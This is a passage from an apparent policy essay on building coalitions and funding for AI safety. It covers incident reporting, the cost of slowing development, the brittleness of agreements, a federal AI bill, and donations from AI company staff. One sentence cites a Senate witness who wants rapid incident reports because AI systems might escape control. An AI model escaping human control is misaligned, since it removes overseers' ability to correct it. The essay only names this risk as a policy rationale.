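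Incident reporting also has support from both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor support it as part of resilience, and a witness called for rapid reports in a statement for the Senate hearing because AI systems might escape control. The two sides would want different details in the reports, but one law can require both sets.

Agreement on slowing development is much harder to reach. If AI brings benefits of $1 trillion a year, a six-month delay costs about $500 billion unless something makes up for the lost time. That is 25 times the $20 billion a year that ordinary incidents cost in the earlier example of two projects. Someone who counts only ordinary failures would have to reject the delay, while someone who believes it removes even a small risk of extinction might consider it cheap. Leaving the reasons open can't help here, because they determine whether the delay is worth $500 billion.

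Few people oppose very long-range research such as alignment theory, but a funder who cares only about reliability has no reason to spend part of their budget on it. Its supporters have to find a funder who accepts the argument about catastrophic risk.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are brittle, because nobody knows in advance which new question will break them. The agreements are also stopgaps, and can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. If the drafting is careless, people may agree only that developers should be "responsible", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

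Groups that unite to block a policy may still disagree about what to fund, as the fate of a recent bill shows. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have turned the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and given CAISI more money and authority. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that leading safety groups rejected it. They had allied with child-safety groups, trade unions and populists to defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and most of those allies would never have traded state laws for rules limited to frontier AI. Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he concedes that it would probably have failed anyway.

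Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises the same doubt about a broader coalition. Striking Hollywood writers, people protesting against a local data centre, and researchers studying superintelligence have little in common beyond their opposition to how companies are developing AI. An alliance this large might get a law on audits passed, but it would be poorly suited to advising on how to divide a research budget.

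### Donations from AI company staff

Private donors don't need to persuade voters, and their numbers may soon grow. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public. Many of them believe that AI matters more than anything else and that the US government has handled it badly, and a good number are already persuaded by the catastrophe argument. Extinction may therefore be one of the strongest messages for raising money from the people who build AI, even if it is one of the weakest for a mass campaign.

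Leicht, writing about political donations, worries mainly that few organisations are ready to use the money. He says that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington have the staff and contacts to spend it, and that they mostly use similar tactics. Donors could give these groups more than they can use well, which would invite suspicion and a backlash, or they could hold off. Visible industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether. He recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives, including some that can work with both parties and with donors who dislike the current alliance.

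For research, the shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving suggests a similar problem. A new donor may add little by funding projects that an existing foundation would have funded anyway, but could add much more by paying for new grantmakers or for long-range work that governments find hard to defend. These donors will owe their wealth to AI companies, and any who keep their shares will have a financial interest in rapid progress. That could make them reluctant to pay for campaigns to slow development, although several researchers have given up their jobs, and Coxon his equity, to call for a slowdown.
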